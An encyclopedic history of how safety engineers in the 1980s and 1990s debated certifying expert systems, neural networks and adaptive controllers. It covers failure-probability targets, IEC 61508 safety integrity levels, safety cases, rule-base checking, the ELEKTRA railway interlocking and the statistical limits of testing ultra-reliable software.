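# Artificial intelligence in safety-critical software: the late-1990s debate over hazards, assurance and certification

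## What a certified system had to show, and what was called AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include airliner flight controls, railway signals, nuclear reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines. Before such a system enters service, an authority or independent assessor normally has to accept it formally, which is called certification. In the 1990s developers began submitting systems containing artificial intelligence (AI) to assessors. AI then meant mainly expert systems, neural networks and controllers that adjust themselves in use. Safety engineers spent much of the decade arguing over what evidence anyone could produce for such systems and whether to refuse them outright. Standards committees are still revising the relevant clauses in 2026.

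The engineers entered that argument with recent doubts about software of any kind. Electromechanical relays did the logic in industrial safety systems until the 1980s, as Lundteigen recounts in *Functional Safety* (2026), and when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists questioned whether safety systems should use them at all. Relay circuits were fairly easy to understand and check, whereas a fault in a program could stay hidden for a long time until some operating condition triggered it. Programs were also easy to change, and each change could introduce a new fault. Rushby (1989), in *Formal Methods and Critical Systems In the Real World*, blamed a bug in the control system of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, for the deaths of three patients and serious injuries to several more.

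### From hazards to numbers

Assessment starts with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to an accident in some circumstances. Hazard analysis is the search for such states and for ways to remove or guard against them. In *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, Rushby (1993) gives the example of fire, where the hazards are combustible material, a source of ignition and a supply of oxygen. Designers first try to remove these by using materials that do not burn or leaving out machinery that sparks. If that is not enough, they add an extinguishing system, which needs its own analysis because it may go off when there is no fire.

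New hazards appear as a design becomes more detailed. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, shows this with a railway level crossing. At the outset, an analyst can list the obvious hazards, such as the barrier staying up when a train approaches or stopping halfway. Once the designers put the train sensors and the processor in different places, a severed cable becomes a hazard too. If the programmers then choose C, they add the hazard of code constructs that have more than one possible meaning.

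The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators worked together, gave guidance on how unlikely each of these should be for large aircraft in AMJ 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis*. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. A "major" failure condition, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, should have a probability of the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. For a "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few of the occupants, the limit is 10⁻⁷. For a "catastrophic" one, which would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, it is 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours.

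The last figure comes from a short piece of arithmetic. Harper (2000), in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, reports it like this. Large aircraft have about one fatal accident per million flying hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems cause about a tenth of these, and human error, weather and other factors cause the rest. A new type should be no worse than the types already flying, so its systems may together cause at most one fatal accident in ten million hours. If there are about 100 different system failures that could bring the aircraft down, each gets a hundredth of that allowance:

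10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷, and 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The JAA text refers to "serious" accidents where Harper refers to fatal ones, and it describes the 100 as an arbitrary assumption. The American counterpart, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figures to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators found it laborious to add up every catastrophic risk on the aircraft, so they divided by 100 in order to judge each one separately.

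Rushby derives the same number a second way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none is to occur in the life of the fleet, the allowed probability of each is again about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The two derivations are only partly independent, because both assume a hundred failure conditions. The FAA warns against relying on the figure. It is not a target for accident rates, and an applicant who meets it on paper has still not complied if experience shows that the failure can happen. Harper thought the whole argument presupposed a human pilot, an objection that came up in the debate of autumn 2000.

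Outside aviation, the numbers came from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, first published in 1998. Engineers following the standard estimate the risk that equipment poses without protection, compare it with the risk that society tolerates, and add safety functions to reduce the risk to that level. They assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen sets out the ranges for these levels from the 2010 edition, and the hourly ranges match those that Ladkin gives for the first edition.

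| SIL | Function needed less than once a year on average: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often, or all the time: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The "dead man's handle" on a British train is a lever that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses and lets go, the emergency brakes come on. By Ladkin's account, a railway needs this function less than once a year across the whole system, so at SIL 4 it could fail about once in 10,000 years. That is stricter than anyone needs, and SIL 2 or 3 would do. At the other end of the scale, a function that may fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours falls below SIL 1. The standard gives no guidance on how to build such a function, although people may still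 depend on it.

### Why software has only design faults

Numbers like these suit hardware, because physical parts wear out and records of many similar parts yield a failure rate. Even so, engineers can overlook a way for hardware to fail. In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed over Thailand after a thrust reverser, a device for slowing the aircraft on the runway, deployed in flight. A mechanical interlock should have made that impossible, and nobody knew of a way it could fail. Ladkin relates that tests after the crash showed that the interlock's rubber seals grew brittle with age and could shed hard particles, which could lodge in a valve and stop it from closing.

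Software does not wear out, as Rushby observed in 1989, so every failure it causes comes from a fault in its design. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, defines design faults broadly to include errors in the specification, mismatches between the specification and the design, and mistakes in implementing the design. Engineers call the resulting failures systematic, as opposed to random. Every copy of a program fails whenever it receives the inputs that trigger the fault. Running the same program on three computers therefore protects an aircraft against a burnt-out chip but not against an error in the code.

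For this reason the JAA guidance left software out of its probability calculations: nobody could feasibly say how many errors, or of what kind, remained in a finished program. It sent applicants instead to the aviation industry's software guidelines, known in their 1992 version as DO-178B. These grade software from level A, where a malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E. The 10⁻⁹ stays with the system as a whole, Rushby explains, and the software inside it gets no reliability figure, partly because rates that low are too small to measure. (Two papers of 1993 worked out just how little testing could show.)

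IEC 61508 links software to SILs, but the figures are hard to interpret. Lundteigen describes a SIL as a way to set how much effort and strictness the work requires, alongside its numerical target. The standard therefore recommends particular development techniques at particular levels. Ladkin objects that nobody has shown that a given technique produces software of a given reliability. He reports that typical safety-critical code has about one error per thousand lines, and that the best teams reduce this to about one in 25,000. Because the effects of an error usually can't be predicted, a cautious assessor has to treat each one as potentially dangerous. A program of a few tens of thousands of lines, written to the highest standard then known, might therefore still contain one or two such errors, and a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour can't be calculated from that number.

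### The safety case, the chain of evidence and proof

Without a measured failure rate, an assessor needs an argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. A safety case documents that argument and the evidence for it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. By the time of Bishop and Bloomfield's *A methodology for safety case development* (1998), safety cases were explicitly required for military systems, offshore oil, railways and the nuclear industry. Other standards had near equivalents under other names, such as the "accomplishment summary" of DO-178B.

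For software, much of the evidence took the form of a chain. Engineers wrote down what the system had to do, turned those requirements into a design, turned the design into code, and tested the code. At each link somebody could hold the new document against the previous one. Checking a product against its specification is verification. Checking that the specified behaviour is what people actually need is validation. (Usage varies: Ladkin notes that some branches of engineering have the two words the other way round.)

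Formal methods make the verification links much stronger. Engineers write the specification and the design in mathematical notation and then prove that the design meets the specification. The proof covers every possible input, not only those that somebody thought to test. If the specification for the level crossing says that the barrier must be down within ten seconds of the sensor detecting a train, a proof can establish that the code achieves this for every possible sequence of signals. But if the sensor is 500 metres up the line, a train travelling at 200 kilometres an hour reaches the road in nine seconds, so the crossing can kill someone even though the proof is correct.

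Harper explains why a better proof would not have helped. Every formal system rests on axioms that its users accept without proof, and in system design some of those axioms state what the system should do. Formal methods therefore guide engineers in how to define a system, but not in which system to define. Rushby, an advocate of formal methods, had made the same point in 1989 and added that a proof about a program assumes that the programming language and the hardware behave as their mathematical models describe. Engineers can verify the compiler and then the processor, but the lowest model in the stack always needs some other kind of evidence. Neither limit was a reason to give up proof for conventional software, because people could at least write down its requirements and argue about them. This was harder to do for AI.

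### Three kinds of AI

An expert system draws conclusions from a stored set of rules or facts. Harper describes its two main parts as a rule base, which holds knowledge about the subject, and an inference engine, which does the reasoning. A boiler-room adviser might have the rules "if the pressure is falling and the feed pump is running, there is a leak" and "if there is a leak and people are in the room, sound the alarm". Given the readings, the engine applies the first rule and adds "there is a leak" to its list of facts, which allows it to apply the second rule and sound the alarm.

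An expert system's engine is an ordinary program, so developers can verify it against its requirements in the usual way. The rule base is harder to verify. Developers typically filled it by questioning human experts, because nobody had a complete written account of the right answer in every case. The rules are therefore both the requirement and the program, and a verifier has nothing separate to check them against. Developers can compare the system's advice with an expert's on sample cases, but 30 yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion combinations, and a new rule may interact with any of the old ones. People can at least read the rules. Harper thought the approach might be acceptable for advisory work such as medical diagnosis, since developers can write risk explicitly into the rules and an assessor can look for the cause of an unsafe conclusion.

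A neural network gives up that advantage. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that its developers set by fitting example data. The smallest version is a single unit with two inputs, say the temperature *x*₁ and the vibration *x*₂ of a pump, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The unit works out

*s* = 0.8*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 2

and warns of a breakdown if *s* is above zero. With both readings at 1, *s* is 0.3 and the unit gives a warning. If the vibration drops to 0.5, *s* is −0.45 and it stays silent. No engineer chose 0.8 or 1.5. A training procedure started from arbitrary values, compared the unit's answers with records of pumps that had and had not failed, and nudged the numbers until the answers mostly agreed. A useful network joins many such units in layers, so that each weight affects a great many answers.

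The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to verify, but an assessor learns almost nothing from it because the network's behaviour depends on weights learned from data. A set of training examples replaces the written requirement that should exist. If none of the examples shows a pump running in a frost, no document specifies what the network should do in that case, and a reviewer can't find the omission by reading the weights. The network can still be tested, since with fixed weights it always gives the same output for the same input, and much of the later argument was about testing.

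The difficulty can also arise without training. Harper describes a six-legged walking machine by Randall Beer and colleagues, whose controller was built from neuron-like elements that the researchers had defined. Connections between the elements for different legs set up waves of activity, which produced the "tripod" gait of a real insect. Harper calls such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from the parts and their surroundings together and no single part encodes it. An assessor therefore could not trace the requirement "walks without falling over" to any one component.

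An adaptive controller keeps changing its own parameters after it enters service. For example, an autopilot might set the rudder angle to *K* times the heading error, raising *K* if the aircraft is heavily loaded and responds sluggishly, and lowering it if the aircraft starts to swing from side to side. Such a controller might cope with damage or wear that no designer foresaw. But if *K* was 2.0 throughout the certification tests and has risen to 3.1 six months later, the aircraft no longer has the controller that was tested. A proof about the original controller has the same limitation because, as Harper notes, a proof holds for one version of a system, and a changed design needs a new one.

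A designer can try to prove a property of the adjustment rule itself, such as that *K* never leaves a range in which the aircraft stays stable. Harper looked to related stability proofs in doctoral research. These proofs hold only while outside disturbances stay within certain bounds, so someone still has to find out how strong the wind can get.

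## 1985 to 1993: expert systems in safety-related roles

Expert systems were considered for serious use before neural networks were, and the argument over whether anyone could assure them began with missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would have relied on software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years working on programs for military aircraft, served on a panel advising on its computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter.

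### Parnas's objection to rules of thumb

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with a reason to distrust all software. A beam that sags a little under one tonne will sag slightly more under 1.1 tonnes, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can infer the results in between. Engineers can't do this with software, because a program has a huge number of separate states and a small change in one input can produce a completely different output. Mathematical logic might one day let engineers analyse programs as calculus lets them analyse beams, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines.

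Parnas then distinguished two meanings of AI. Some people used the term for any program that solved a problem that had previously needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, often achieved by studying the problem and applying ordinary science. Others meant the technique behind expert systems, which encodes the rules of thumb ("heuristics") that human experts report. He considered this technique dangerous because the reported rules turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers respond to each failure by adding another rule, and eventually nobody understands the program well enough to predict its behaviour. He trusted such programs "even less than I trust unstructured conventional programs".

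Enthusiasts always cited the same success, an expert system that configured VAX computers. Parnas thought an ordinary algorithm could probably do the job, because VAX computers consist of well-understood parts, and he had read that the program had become very hard to maintain. He considered missile defence an even worse candidate for an expert system, because he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, and if no one could, there was no expert to question.

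John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took the other side. In a letter, McCarthy (1985) wrote that opponents of the programme had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". Even if that was right, an assessor can refuse to certify a system without predicting that it will fail, because the developers have to show that it will work. Parnas complained that developers of heuristic programs had very little evidence that their programs would work.

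### Saying how badly a system may perform

The problem soon had practical importance for NASA, which was looking at expert systems for airliner cockpits. These systems would diagnose faults in flight or advise pilots on fuel and thrust, though no airliner yet carried one. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, Rushby (1988) quoted Parnas's passage about inconsistent rules and asked how much of the problem engineers could solve.

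Expert systems usually had no written requirements, so nobody could say what counted as a failure. A wrong diagnosis of a patient or an engine may look reasonable until somebody performs an autopsy or strips the engine down. Rushby cited two engineers, Green and Keyes, who described the vicious circle this caused. Customers did not ask for verification of expert systems because no one knew how to do it, and no one learned how because customers did not ask.

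Rushby addressed this problem by dividing the requirements into service requirements and competency requirements. Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, such as input formats, speed and the explanations that the system must offer. Engineers can specify and test these as they would for any program. Competency requirements cover the expertise itself, which Rushby divided into desired and minimum competency. The desired competency is how well the system should perform, which developers may only be able to express by comparison with a human expert. The minimum competency is the worst performance allowed, and Rushby thought that developers could often state this exactly.

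His example was AALPS, a program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best plan, let alone check that the program had found it. But the aircraft has to stay in balance throughout a parachute drop, while heavy equipment shifts inside it before going out. A separate program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage and reject any plan that takes it outside the limits. This gives the developers a precise safety requirement even without a definition of the best plan.

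Rushby described several ways to measure desired competency. In an evaluation of MYCIN, a medical expert system, a panel of experts judged its recommendations alongside those of nine people, from students to faculty members, without knowing which were which. The panel judged MYCIN correct in only 65% of cases, but none of the nine people scored above 62.5%. When an expert system diagnoses faults in a machine, developers may not need expert judges. If they have an accurate mathematical model of an electrical circuit, for example, they can put a fault into the model, give the symptoms to the expert system and check whether it names the right fault. They can automatically repeat this test as often as they like.

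He also suggested comparing an expert system with a simple weighted sum. Psychologists had found that such formulas could beat human experts. In one study, judges predicted students' grades at the University of Oregon with an average validity of 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A formula that weighted all the information equally scored 0.60, and one fitted to the actual grades scored 0.69. On 453 hailstorm forecasting cases, an expert system scored 0.38 for skill and the best weighted sum scored 0.36, at a tiny fraction of the cost. An expert system that can't clearly beat a one-line formula is hard to justify in a critical role, although the formula gives no explanation for its results and can't recognise an exceptional case.

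Actual testing fell well short of this. The developers of R1, the VAX program that Parnas had criticised, planned to check batches of 50 orders. They cut the batches to ten, used the most recent orders, and approved the program after five batches. Many of the orders were trivial. A year later a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Rushby argued that developers designed such tests to show that a system could perform like an expert, whereas a safety assessor needs to know how often it performs badly.

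Rushby wanted testers to look for bad behaviour. At a minimum, they should make every rule fire at least once and fail to fire at least once. They should change inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, which would test for the lack of continuity that worried Parnas. They should also run the system in a special mode that follows every line of reasoning, since in normal use it stops at the first one that succeeds. None of these tests would yield a failure rate. Nobody had collected systematic failure data for any AI software, and Rushby thought it rash to assume that the formulas used to predict the reliability of ordinary programs would apply to it.

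### How a small rule base goes wrong

Three rules for controlling a boiler are enough to show the main hazards:

1. If the pressure is above 10 bar, turn the burner down.
2. If the pressure is below 6 bar, turn the burner up.
3. If the water level is low, shut the burner off.

When several rules apply at once, an expert system needs a way to choose between them. Suppose this one uses the rule with the most conditions and, if there is a tie, the rule that comes first in the list.

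Now suppose the pressure drops to 5 bar while the water is low. Rules 2 and 3 both apply but call for opposite actions. Each has one condition, so the system applies rule 2 because of its place in the list, and turns up the heat under a boiler that is running dry. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the two are hazardous when combined with a tie-break that the expert who supplied them may not have known about.

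A missing rule is harder to notice. If the water gauge fails and sends no reading, none of the three rules covers this case. Some expert systems treat anything they can't deduce as false, a convention known as the closed world assumption. Such a system can't deduce that the water is low, so it continues as if there were enough water.

The rules can also give a wrong answer just outside the situations that the expert had in mind. An operator thinking of a boiler in normal running would agree to rule 2. But when the boiler is started on a cold morning, the pressure is zero, so rule 2 applies and the system keeps turning the burner up, although heating cold metal too quickly can crack it. A human operator would know that starting up requires different handling, but the system has no rule for it and no way to detect that its rules don't cover the situation.

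Finally, somebody improves the system. The water level often dips for a few seconds before the feed pump catches up, and the staff are tired of needless shutdowns. An engineer adds a fourth rule:

4. If the water level is low and the feed pump is running, leave the burner as it is.

This rule has two conditions, so it takes priority over rule 3 whenever the pump is running. If the boiler has a leak that the pump can't keep up with, the burner now stays on while the water runs out. Rule 3 is unchanged, and an old test of it with the pump switched off would still pass. Adding one reasonable-looking rule was enough to create this hazard. Parnas had complained about this kind of trial-and-error growth.

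### What checking and proof could find

Several research groups had written programs to look for such faults. One, CHECK, searched for pairs of rules with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions, circular chains of rules, and values that no rule covered. It would have missed the clash between rules 2 and 3, because their conditions are different. Rushby preferred a method due to Bellman and Walter. For the boiler, it would collect all the conditions that lead to "turn the burner up" and those that lead to "shut the burner off", then check whether both sets can hold at the same time. Low pressure and low water can occur together, so the rules conflict. The method also works when a conclusion depends on a long chain of rules and no single pair appears to conflict.

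The same approach can find gaps. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, a set of rules was supposed to give a variable one of three values in every situation. Rushby tried to prove this with a theorem prover, but the proof failed. When a certain condition was false, one rule covered readings above 6 and another covered readings below 6, but no rule covered a reading of exactly 6. He changed "below 6" to "6 or below", and the prover confirmed the corrected set in a couple of seconds.

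But these tools lacked a firm foundation because their designers had not defined consistency properly. In ordinary logic, a set of statements is consistent if all of them are true in at least one situation. The boiler rules meet that definition because there are many situations in which the pressure and the water level are not both low. But an engineer needs to know that the rules never conflict in any situation that could arise, which also depends on how the inference engine selects between them. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems.

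For safety, the most useful thing to prove was the minimum competency. Rushby demonstrated this with a toy expert system that packs groceries into bags that may break at 30 pounds. A bag counts as full when it holds six large items, twelve medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh at most four pounds each, and the others at most two. With six products and orders of up to 100 items, there are about 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders, too many to test. Instead, Rushby started with an empty bag, which is safe, and checked whether each rule could make a safe bag unsafe. The rules for large and medium items can't, because six large items or twelve medium ones weigh at most 24 pounds. The rule for small items fails the check because it allows a fifteenth item in a bag whose first fourteen weigh 28 pounds, which can bring the total to 30.

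As at the level crossing, a proof does not protect against a hazard that nobody wrote down. Neither a consistency check nor a completeness check would reveal the hazard on the cold morning, because the three boiler rules do not contradict each other and rule 2 covers the case. Finding it requires someone who knows that cold metal can crack.

For that reason Rushby cared more about where the rules came from than about tools for checking them. He reported a comparison between two expert systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Developers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checking program found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed ten of 14 simulated faults. For the second system, they built a model of how the power supply worked and mechanically generated 75 rules from it. The checking program raised no warnings, and the system diagnosed all 14 faults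 and took half as long to develop. Fourteen faults is a small test, but the second system was also easier to assess, because engineers could check the model against the satellite and treat the rules much as they treat the machine code that a compiler produces.

Rushby therefore recommended that developers of critical systems abandon rule-based expert systems whose rules had no causal model behind them. One could object that human experts often have no explicit model either, but he replied that people also bring common sense to a problem and that society forgives them mistakes it would not accept from a machine. He also suggested that software with the most stringent requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour.

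### Advice to nuclear operators

The nuclear industry wanted expert systems despite such doubts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a series of technical volumes on the subject, including *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) and *Expert Systems in the Nuclear Industry* (1992). It also held a specialists' meeting in Tel Aviv in October 1993. According to the IAEA (1994), the meeting aimed to identify new tools that might speed up development and trends that might hold it back.

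Expert systems usually served as advisers. After an alarm, a control room may show operators many readings at once, and an expert system can suggest what has gone wrong or which procedure applies. In the foreword to *Use of Computers to Enhance Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis and Operator Response* (1998), the IAEA called expert systems "very powerful tools" for supporting operators. American utilities were reluctant to let expert systems interact with safety-related plant systems. Most American applications advised on other equipment, although one presented emergency procedures.

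Rushby reported folklore that users of advisory systems either ignored them or relied on them completely. This casts doubt on the idea that advisory systems, which seem safer than automatic controllers because a person can reject a bad suggestion, need little scrutiny. If people always follow the advice, the system is in effect an automatic controller, and an assessor would have to examine it carefully. If nobody uses the system, it is safe enough, but there is no reason to install it.

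Better explanations might help. Most expert systems could list the rules behind their advice, which tends to make the advice sound well founded. Rushby passed on a proposal that they should also list the information they had not used. If the boiler system reported "turn the burner up; I did not use the water level", an operator would have a reason to check the gauge. This only works if the operator has time to check, and operators have the least time in emergencies, when they most need advice.

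### ELEKTRA: the expert system as guard

In 1985 Alcatel Austria, then part of the American company ITT, began to develop ELEKTRA, an electronic railway interlocking in which an expert system had a more critical job. An interlocking prevents signallers from setting up dangerous movements. For example, it keeps a signal from turning green until the points (the movable rails at a junction) are locked in position and the track ahead is clear.

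At a 1986 symposium, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher described a rule-based safety module for a railway signalling system (*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, 1987). They were building a complete prototype in OPS83, an AI programming language, with between 100 and 200 safety rules. One such rule might be "if a route crosses a set of points that is not locked, do not clear the signal". The module checked the proposed actions of the rest of the system to keep it safe, but did not plan train movements itself. Engineers call such an independent monitor a safety bag, and IEC 61508 later described the technique under that name, in a different clause from the one on AI.

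An expert system used as a guard must respond in time, but the AI languages of the time were slow and handled interruptions badly. *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control for Production* (Barachini and Theuretzbacher, 1988) explained how an interruption could cause errors. When a new fact arrives, which on a railway might be "the track is clear", the inference engine works out which rules it affects. Suppose it affects twelve, and after the engine has processed six of them, an outside signal interrupts it because the fact is no longer true. The interrupting program cancels the six existing results, but the engine then resumes where it stopped and adds the other six, which depend on the outdated fact.

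They therefore designed a new language, PAMELA, in which the engine always finishes such an update before it accepts another change. Urgent changes wait in a queue by priority, and programmers can mark rules to fire as soon as their conditions are met, ahead of everything else. By then the company was using PAMELA to write an expert system of several hundred rules for monitoring railway stations.

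*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) says the interlocking was first installed in 1989 and that about 15 were in operation. It describes a system with two channels of different design, for safety, on triplicated hardware that keeps it running when a component fails. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reported an installation with 188 sets of points at a marshalling yard in Wels. Alcatel called this installation the largest electronic interlocking in Austria. Thales, which later sold the product, rates it at SIL 4 and still describes two different software channels.

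An expert system was thus used in railway signalling while Rushby was advising developers to keep most such systems out of critical work. One reason this was possible is that a safety bag can only block commands from the main channel. If it wrongly refuses a movement, the signals stay red and passengers are late, while wrongly allowing one can cause an accident only if the main channel issues a dangerous command at the same moment. This depends on the railway having a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and in medicine, where John Fox and Subrata Das later worked on expert systems, withholding a treatment can do as much harm as giving it.

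The restriction to refusals also removes two of the hazards in the boiler example. If any one rule can block a movement, two rules can't pull in opposite directions and their order does not matter. Adding a rule can only block more movements, so a careless addition may cause delays but can't disable the protection that was already there. (An exception, such as "allow this movement even if the points are not locked", would bring the old trouble back.)

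The rules also differed in content. A medical expert may find it hard to explain how they reach a diagnosis, whereas signal engineers had for generations written down which movements a railway must forbid. In Rushby's terms, the rules were a minimum competency requirement in executable form. A signal engineer could read each rule and say whether it was right. Parnas's objections mostly did not apply, since the rules were not rules of thumb and did not have to be discovered by trial and error. ELEKTRA was AI mainly because its developers wrote the safety module in an AI language.

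Engineers who later had to put AI into a critical system were usually advised to do the opposite and surround the AI with conventional components that could overrule it. Harper repeated this advice in 2000, whereas in ELEKTRA the rules did the overruling. Both arrangements rely on the overruling component being simpler than the one it checks, and a list of forbidden movements can be simpler than a program that runs a station.

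A missing rule remained dangerous because the safety bag allowed any kind of movement that no rule covered, leaving only the main channel to protect the railway. Designing the two channels separately helps if their designers forget different things, but not if the omission is in a requirements document that both used.

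## 1993: how much testing can show about a black box

Nobody can judge a neural network's weights by reading them, as a signal engineer could with ELEKTRA's rules, so its developers depend far more on testing. In black-box testing, they feed in inputs, check the outputs and count the failures, without using any knowledge of what happens inside. This method works on both hand-written code and trained weights. Two 1993 papers worked out how much confidence such testing can give. Both dealt with ordinary software, but the same arithmetic later became a strong argument against using AI in critical roles.

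### From clean runs to a failure rate

A faulty program fails every time it meets an input that triggers the fault, but it can still be given a failure probability because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA, took this approach in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where *p* is the fraction of inputs that cause a failure.

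Such a program gets through one random input with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it fails once in 100 inputs, it still has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. Its chance of passing 300 tests is only 4.9%. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, an assessor needs enough tests to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ down to 1 − *C*:

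*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 299 tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), which reprints part 7 of IEC 61508 from 2000, gives 300. For *p* = 10⁻⁵ and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives 690,773 and the standard gives 690,000. The standard's figures are for engineers who want to reuse software based on its service record.

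When *p* is small, the formula reduces to about 3/*p* tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%. The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of tests. An annex to the standard lists the failure-free experience needed for each SIL, using the strict end of each range. The years below are for a single copy running day and night.

| SIL | Failure-free demands, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, at 95% confidence | The same hours in years |
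|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 |

The last row corresponds to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for catastrophic failures on large aircraft. At 99% confidence, the required test time rises to about 525,000 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system, the wait would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years, and such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

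Faster testing saves much time only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try one in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 16 days. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs per second, and testing each one takes about as long as processing it in flight.

Debugging doesn't provide a short cut either. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%, and extended the trend. The program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to start by finding the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and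 Strigini (1993) cited a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

### What an assessor has to believe beforehand

One could object that assessors don't judge a program by testing alone, because they also know who wrote it and how carefully. Littlewood and Strigini accounted for this knowledge with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

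They began with an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, this assessor should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

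Complete ignorance is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini conceded, so they also let the assessor start with an opinion. Two numbers describe it, roughly as if the assessor had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. The chance of surviving another *t* hours becomes

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

Suppose the program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers can run it for only a thousand. An assessor could reach that level of confidence by starting with an opinion in which *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837. Under this opinion, the program has a 45.8% chance before any testing. The thousand hours of testing raise this to 50%, so nearly all the final confidence comes from the assessor's initial opinion.

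Their example is somewhat too neat. With *a* = 0.1003 and *b* = 1, the assessor expects the program either to fail very soon or to last a very long time, and starts at 25% but still reaches 50%. The test contributes more to the final confidence here, but the assessor also needs a basis for the initial 25% belief that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

Confidence could come from the developers' past record. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. Even this assumes that the projects are alike and that the earlier products are known to have reached the required level. A mathematical proof adds confidence too, but the proof may contain a mistake.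 Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these sources would improve the result only a little.

They did not deny that very reliable software exists. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from very many copies in use, whereas an assessor has to decide before a system enters service.

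The limits of testing were a bigger problem for neural networks than for conventional programs, because networks in 1993 had little documentation to review and few similar predecessors to provide the confidence that testing could not.

### Three programs and a vote

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take the majority output. With three versions, the result is wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If each fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. About a month of testing would show that each version meets its own target, so the method seems to avoid the impossible test.

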